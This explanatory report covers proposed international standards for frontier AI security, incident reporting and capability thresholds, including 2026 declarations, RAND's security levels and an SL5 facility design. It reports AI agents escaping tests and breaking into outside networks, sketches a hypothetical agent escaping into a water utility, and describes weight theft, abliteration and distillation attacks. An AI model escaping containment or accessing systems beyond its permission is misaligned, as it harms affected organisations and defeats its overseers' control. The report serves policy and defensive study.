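# International standards for AI security, incident containment and release thresholds among advanced AI states

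## What would an international standard for advanced AI cover?

An international standard for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of common rules for the states and companies that build the most capable AI systems. It could specify how developers must secure these systems and what developers and governments must do when a system escapes, is stolen or causes an accident. It could also specify which test results call for stronger controls or forbid release. Pressure for common rules grew in 2026, when AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. That September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

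### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarise a contract. Lawmakers and experts draw the boundary differently. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, a model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led panel, instead defines frontier AI by capability, so the boundary moves as the technology does.

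Governments like to count the calculations used to train a model because they can do so before training starts, whereas the model's capabilities often become clear only after training or even after release (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The count has since become a rougher guide to capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is in use. California's count includes the refinement but not the computation during use.

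A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A thief would want them because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open weights, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Negotiators would have little to argue about over this term, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the World Internet Conference both describe an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks, acts on its surroundings and needs little human oversight.

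A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists four usual elements: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safety measures for each threshold, a commitment to test for those capabilities, and a plan for emergencies. The paper also matches American developers' thresholds to the dangers named by TC260, a Chinese standards committee: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. It infers an emerging global consensus from this match, which is a generous reading because two parties can fear the same weapon and still set different thresholds for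 it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that even the companies' own thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one.

### Where in a model's life a rule can apply

A rule can apply to training, testing, internal use, release, or use after release. Before training, a government can require developers to report their plans, and Belfield would eventually also require a risk assessment or even official approval. Testing begins while the developer is still refining the model, and a rule can specify what testers must look for and how independent they must be.

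Outsiders see the least of how a model is used before any customer has it, when only the developer's own staff are using it. California's law counts a model as deployed only once a third party can use it, but it also requires the largest developers to review the risks before using a model extensively in-house. They must send the state summaries of their assessments, by default every three months. An international rule that began at release would miss this period, when the weights are already worth stealing.

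The release condition is the form in which a model is released, which can be access for vetted users, a public service that runs on the developer's computers, or open weights. After release, the developer can watch for misuse, update the model or switch the service off, but only while it alone holds the weights.

### How the three parts fit together

Security includes protecting model weights from theft and isolation, which means keeping a model inside its training or test environment. Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading once it has begun. Thresholds determine how strict the security must be. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, that indicates higher risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. That wording, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier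 Safety Frameworks* (2025), predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

The threshold a model crosses in testing determines how well the developer must guard its weights and in what form, if any, the developer may release it. If an incident still happens, it triggers containment and a notice to other states it could harm.

Suppose a company in country A trains a model called Heron. Testers find that it can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, which crosses the agreed threshold for cyberattacks. The company must then guard the weights against thieves backed by a foreign state, and it may offer Heron only to vetted security firms. These stronger safeguards would not have applied if the tests had failed to reveal Heron's full ability. Three months later, an agent running on Heron escapes from an internal test and enters the computers of a water utility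 in country B. The company stops every running copy, cancels the passwords the agent has collected, preserves the logs and informs its own government. Country A then tells country B what the agent did and how to recognise its traces.

California law already contains much of this chain. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the response to critical safety incidents. They must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But each developer writes its own thresholds, and the reports go to a Californian office. A theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which would be late for a warning to another country. The World Internet Conference's panel recommends a similar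 sequence for harms that could spread widely and be hard to reverse: tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and means for people to take over, roll back or shut down the system.

Notice to other states is the least developed link. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that oblige companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An American and a Chinese official discussed an emergency channel in September 2026, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of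 Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

### Standard, code, declaration or treaty

People use "international standard" loosely for instruments of very different force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body | Nobody by itself; those who adopt it, or who must follow it under a law or contract | Loss of a certificate or contract; a penalty if a law requires the standard |
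| Code of practice | A regulator or experts it appoints, usually with industry | Companies that sign it | Closer scrutiny; a penalty if the company also breaks the law behind the code |
| Political declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | Its signatories, politically but not in law | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Treaty | Governments | States that ratify it; companies usually through national law | Whatever the treaty provides, such as dispute settlement; other parties may suspend it or leave |

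Technical standards can gain force through laws like California's, which requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is based on the AI Act of 2024, and companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

In the Paris call for AI safety and security, a political declaration of November 2026, several governments and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, neither the United States nor China had signed when it appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without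 ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau did not object to the text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

Legal force does not guarantee that the right states take part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate the Council's 2024 treaty on AI, but none came from continental East Asia. China was therefore absent. Leaders can also reach an understanding weaker than any declaration. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement contained the agreement. Neither side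 could therefore cite a text against the other.

The instruments can also support one another. A treaty could state the duties and leave test methods to technical standards, which experts can revise without states ratifying the treaty again. Belfield proposed that states first regulate training, security and release at home. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance.

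### Which states would have to take part

An advanced AI state is one that can train or run frontier models, either on its territory or through its companies. The United States and China both qualify, though measures of their strength diverge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones, but this count does not show whose models were strongest. The United States is far ahead in computing capacity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) credits it with 67% of the AI data-centre capacity identified worldwide in 2024, and with 73% of the capacity expected by 2030, against about 5% for China. The forecast relies on publicly announced plans, so it may understate the capacity of countries that disclose little.

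Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models but, by outside estimates, use less computation than California's threshold. Other states matter for what they can test, host or regulate. The United Kingdom and Japan have testing institutes, and the European Union has a large market and a law that puts duties directly on developers.

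The number of parties an agreement would need depends on whether it binds developers or states. Belfield expected rules to reach only five to ten companies, because frontier training takes vast and visible data centres, but he conceded that the case would weaken if developers learned to do without them. The supply-chain study measures concentration on an index that reaches 10,000 when a single producer supplies everything. For developers, the index was near 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty producers of equal size, though the sample probably includes many firms behind the leaders. For countries, it was about 5,539 in 2026 on a provisional count, equivalent to fewer than two. These figures favour an agreement between states, since very few governments would have to sign and each could then deal with its own developers.

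### Why national rules may not be enough

A country could regulate its own developers well and still be exposed to dangerous models that its rules don't reach. Weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them can run the model in any country with enough chips, outside the developer's monitoring and the law that bound the developer. A company abroad could also publish the weights of an equally capable model, which others could then run without those restrictions.

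AI agents can act across borders without anyone stealing the underlying model. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA recounted. The affected government may not know which model was responsible or whether anyone ordered the action, and it could mistake an accident for a foreign attack. The developer's government may have this information, or may not have heard of the incident.

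Competition is another reason, though it is supported more by argument than by measurement. A developer that delays a release to add safeguards can lose customers to one that does not, and Anterola and colleagues warn of a potential race to the bottom without common minimum thresholds. In July 2026 Transformer's newsletter commentary *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* asserted that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and tend to release their weights. It called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so the same worry can lead a state to restrain its rival's industry instead of agreeing on rules with it.

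One strong national or regional law might spread by itself if developers found it cheaper to follow it everywhere. Scholars disagree about whether European law has this effect. Schwab and colleagues set out the view that a developer can sell an identical model worldwide and supply the extra documents only in Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the European code apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the study, which leaves out the United States and China, only the European Union imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Even if European law does spread this way, the incentive works only on companies that want European customers. It does not affect a stolen copy, or a model that a developer outside Europe keeps for its own use.

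## What have governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, many governments had publicly supported testing frontier models before release and warning one another about serious incidents, but they had not agreed on the details needed to check whether a state or company had kept its commitments. None of the texts is a treaty. The most specific promises on testing and shutdown come from groups without the United States and China, while the understandings between those two countries specify little about what either must do.

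### Seoul and the search for common thresholds

Governments came closest to setting thresholds together at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a ministerial statement, 27 states, including the United States but not China, and the European Union said they planned to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples of what might cross that point included a model that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by copying itself without permission.

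The states planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025, but that plan appears to have lapsed. The leaders' statement from that summit contained no thresholds for severe risk, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The declarations of 2026 contain no common list of thresholds either. In September 2026, some of the same governments were still asking for an institution that could act "when capability thresholds are crossed", without naming any thresholds.

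The companies' commitments at the Seoul summit fared better than the governments'. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The companies also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff. Many did publish frameworks, though they chose their own thresholds.

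### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The published text (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and prime minister of Finland. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, which may be because another country had joined or because Finland's two signatures were counted separately. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at that point.

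The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

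The word "mandatory" is odd here because the leaders address that request to companies. A company can require tests of its own models, but only a government can impose them on its competitors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation. The leaders mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, but they ask for no specific protection of weights or test environments.

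### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group of nine governments and nine companies made firmer promises by signing the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already backed the Call for Control. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not been on its launch list. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They include both Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke into it in July. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

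The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and test methods. The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would help states agree on thresholds, which is hard while their testers measure different things. But the framework does not exist yet, and the signatories set no date for it.

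The declaration's promise on shutdown would probably change practice the most. Developers committed to fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover stolen copies or weights that anyone can download.

The other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices, which would let a company carry on much as before. Signatories promise strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so this promise requires little in a country that has no such standards.

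Governments recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing "timely" information about them, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A government that reported an escape after a month could argue that it had kept its word. Governments make a firmer commitment to company employees, who will be offered confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels matter because employees may be the only people who know about an accident that happened before release.

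The declaration imposes no duty to protect model weights from theft. The developers do acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also defend open-weight development and its benefits for research and safety.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days after Paris, the United States signed a declaration that is mainly about supply chains but does deal with theft. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the announcement, dates the signing to 15 November and names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), the American official Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission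 to sign the following week. Those four signatures have not been confirmed.

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative of December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains. Its signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and computer networks, and "sensitive technologies", which include goods, software, materials and knowledge. VOA reported that they also plan to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology that seriously threaten national security. Model weights would fit that description. But the declaration is mainly meant to keep the technology from rivals, and a developer could protect its weights perfectly from them and still have its own agents escape from a test.

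Detailed rules could still come from the five working groups the signatories proposed, including one on AI security and resilience. China is unlikely to welcome such rules. Asked about the declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the field.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China reached their main agreement on AI at a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that Friday. According to this fact sheet, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI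 incidents* (2026), the two countries also established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November.

Neither arrangement obliges anyone to do anything specific. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

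Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the American and Chinese governments to also exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would matter more for common thresholds than the channel would, because neither government could rely on the other's test results without knowing how they were obtained. The channel was still not open in mid-November, and people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

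Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and reports followed that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) took the phrase from an NBC interview in which Trump said that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition". The next day he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details yet on what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

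Chinese official media presented the meeting more cautiously. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", though *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that the plan came with no details or timeline. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. These accounts support a shared wish to reduce the risks and an American intention to negotiate, but Trump is the only source for the claim that the two sides agreed on a minimum. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any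 form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would leave room for a narrow bilateral deal but very little for a world agency.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also reached an unwritten understanding on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says in a single sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks a single target on its own would break the first condition but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns how armies use AI and does not cover how developers secure, test or release it.

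Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The AsiaOne report lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting but does not mention any AI text. According to Stanciuc, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

### The White House accord with six companies

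The US government has obtained more detailed promises from American companies than from the Chinese government. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, and officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes the White House statement on what they agreed.

By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. By the same date they will announce a process for introducing internal controls. These controls should monitor alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have an independent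 board committee review compliance by then.

These are the most precise dates in any of the 2026 texts. They set when a company must have standards, but not what those standards must require. An auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules, so six companies could each pass an audit against a different minimum. The quoted statement doesn't require a company to delay or cancel a release because of a test result, or to report an incident to a foreign government. The accord may still help diplomacy a little, since American officials could hardly offer China a common standard for internal controls that their own companies lacked.

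The US government can act more forcefully. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would have settled some of these questions.

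### The United Nations process

The United Nations is the only forum discussed here where every advanced AI state has a seat, and it has so far produced evidence and proposals. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September, the day of the Call for Control. The brief covers AI safety and the risks of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Biometric Update reported that the panel called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control. Secretary-General António Guterres has invited experts from the frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Their help would matter because the companies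 hold most of the evidence about accidents in their own tests.

The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December. It is meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, so it is unlikely to produce a common standard.

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a more ambitious plan, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Balakrishnan pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. He sees distrust between countries as the main obstacle, so he would start with scientific cooperation on comparable test methods and on reporting incidents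 across borders. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations, though legislators cannot commit their governments. The proposal leaves open whether one country would accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers.

Some technical work has begun without a treaty. In July 2026 the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for AI agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The ITU group that writes security standards increased its work items on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Engineers there can define how an agent proves its identity, what records it must leave and how an operator can suspend it, but only governments can make these rules compulsory.

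### The texts compared

The table sets out what each text contains on the three parts of a possible standard.

| Text | Parties | Force | Security | Incidents | Thresholds and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU; the US but not China | Political | No required level | No deadline for warning other states | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk; no agreed list followed |
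| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including one from China | Voluntary | Investment in protecting unreleased weights | No deadline for warning other states | Each company sets its own and stops if it cannot stay below them |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Political | No required level | Shared reports of serious incidents | Testing before deployment; thresholds mentioned but undefined |
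| US-China arrangements, 25 September 2026 | US and China | Political | None announced | A channel, with no public trigger or deadline | Exchange of views; Bessent later expected an exchange of test methods |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026; dates set 3 December | US government and six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls on models' access to other systems | None in the December statement | Outside auditors; minimum standards inside each company |
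| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies; neither the US nor China | Political | Shutdown mechanisms; no duty to protect weights from theft | "Timely" sharing; a possible cooperation mechanism | Common evaluation framework, still to be written |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | Ten states, including the US | Political | Cooperation against theft and smuggling | None announced | None announced |
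| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | US and China | Oral, according to US officials | None announced | None announced | "Minimum guardrails", undefined |

None of these texts sets a shared numerical threshold for the United States and China, such as a success rate on a cyberattack test above which a developer must add safeguards. They also set no shared security level for model weights and no deadline for one country to warn the other. Suppose the imaginary model Heron belonged to an American company, and its agent entered the computers of a Chinese water utility. No shared threshold would have required the company to guard Heron more closely beforehand. The US government would have agreed in principle to use a channel, but would have to decide for itself whether the break-in was serious enough to report, what to disclose and how long it could wait.

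## What security would protect a dangerous model from theft?

Negotiators who wanted a common security level for model weights could use an existing scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels, SL1 to SL5, ranked by the strongest attacker that the protection should withstand. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recalled. The models came from Meta and Mistral AI.

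### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of the protection RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; people who try the same trick on thousands of targets | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups with other priorities | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
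| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tightly controlled access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the handful of targets they want most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

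To build the scale, the RAND team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. The team used advice from more than 30 experts to estimate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level where attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might have no defence against these methods.

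The levels therefore rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. It also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a treaty that simply required "SL4" would leave the parties to argue about what that meant.

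### Inside an SL5 facility

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning the top level into engineering requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on security staff from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, though the contributors did not necessarily endorse the result. The March 2026 text is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard mainly considers a company whose models can almost do AI research by themselves, which would make the weights worth stealing even if no customer ever used the models.

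A company protecting a dangerous model from theft would train its models and use them internally on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network could link offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted lines. Each line would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, one behind the other, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic.

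The weights would be kept in smaller enclaves inside this network. An enclave would hold only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model. Researchers elsewhere on the network could send the model questions and receive answers but could not open the weights file. Each enclave must fit within one facility and may not connect directly to another enclave. Any transfer above the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks. These restrictions would be a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule.

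Enclave computers may run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and programmers may not work on them interactively. Experiments, including those an AI model writes and runs itself, take place outside the enclave on confined machines with few privileges, which preserves some research speed. The AI chips must also reject unsigned code and decrypt sensitive data only inside the chip. Current products fall short of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not assume that an attacker will tamper with the chip itself. Manufacturers must build in such features before they finalise a design, so developers would have to request them years ahead.

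The building would follow US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. It would have almost no windows, no wireless devices, and interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Shielding would block stray electromagnetic signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times.

At least two people would also have to approve critical operations on the weights, so that a bribed employee could not copy them alone. The company would rate the sensitivity of every job on a five-step scale and rescreen employees every 13 to 18 months. Staff with more access would accept more intrusive conditions, such as reporting foreign contacts and restrictions on their next job. But a private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues do not settle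 whether private vetting would be enough.

Suppliers present a similar problem because someone could alter a chip before it reached the building. The company would inspect hardware for tampering and counterfeits, and require its contractors to impose the same rules on their own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues treat incoming data as part of the supply chain too, since poisoned training text could plant a hidden weakness in a model. The company would hold new data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review suspicious items, but the best current screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker.

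A foreign government would find it hard to rely on this draft. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether that provides meaningful assurance. The draft also uses American specifications, some of them from the National Security Agency (NSA), an agency that a Chinese developer would particularly want to keep out. An international version could instead specify results, such as how much data may leave an enclave, and let each state certify its own equipment.

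### How long would copying take?

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest part of the standard to express as a common number. The time needed to copy a model through the permitted connection is:

copying time in days = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ bytes allowed out per day

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Suppose the imaginary model Heron has a trillion of them, each stored in one byte. The file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (TB). If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte (GB), or 10⁹ bytes, a day, a thief would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to copy out the file, even if the model's owner sends out nothing else.

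The 1 GB figure is only an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues set no number and would adjust the limit to the model's size and the expected attacker. One GB a day is less than twice the speed of an old dial-up modem, but it is enough for roughly 170 million English words. The limit is valuable because the hardware enforces it, so it would still slow down a thief who had taken over the software without anyone noticing.

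The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A thief who compressed each parameter to half a byte, losing some quality, would need 500 days. If the company kept copies in ten enclaves and the thief took a different part from each, 50 days would be enough. A common rule should therefore limit the combined flow from all copies of a model, since otherwise each extra data centre would weaken the protection.

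The limit also suits internal research much better than a public service. If 100 million people each received 10,000 characters from Heron a day, the answers would total about 1 TB, as much data as the weights. The draft standard avoids this problem by allowing no publicly accessible systems on the SL5 network. RAND exempts models in production use from complete isolation and recommends developing hardware that could serve customers without exposing the weights. Until such hardware exists, a company could not sell Heron over the internet, even to vetted security firms, and still meet the draft as written.

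RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views of the effect on legitimate use are understandable, because a research group could work within a limit that would shut down a popular chatbot.

### What the limit does not prevent

A 1 TB disk fits in a pocket, so the limit works only with searches, guards and trustworthy staff. It also does little against a rival who wants the model's abilities but does not need the original weights.

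A rival can obtain many of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. American agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that six companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This is one government's accusation against its rival's industry. If it is right, the companies got what they wanted from the models' answers, and even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped them.

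The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on harmless coding answers may still pick up skills useful for cyberattacks. OpenAI worries most about its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that contain more information than the final answer. In its own tests, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. That is a large improvement if it holds outside the company's tests, but a rival can still train on the ordinary answers that every customer sees. A standard for protecting weights would need an accompanying rule on detecting customers who collect outputs in bulk.

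Research methods are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some of them. They recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold a complete method. There is still good reason to protect weights first, because someone who steals them can start using the model almost at once, while someone who steals a method must still find the chips and data to train one.

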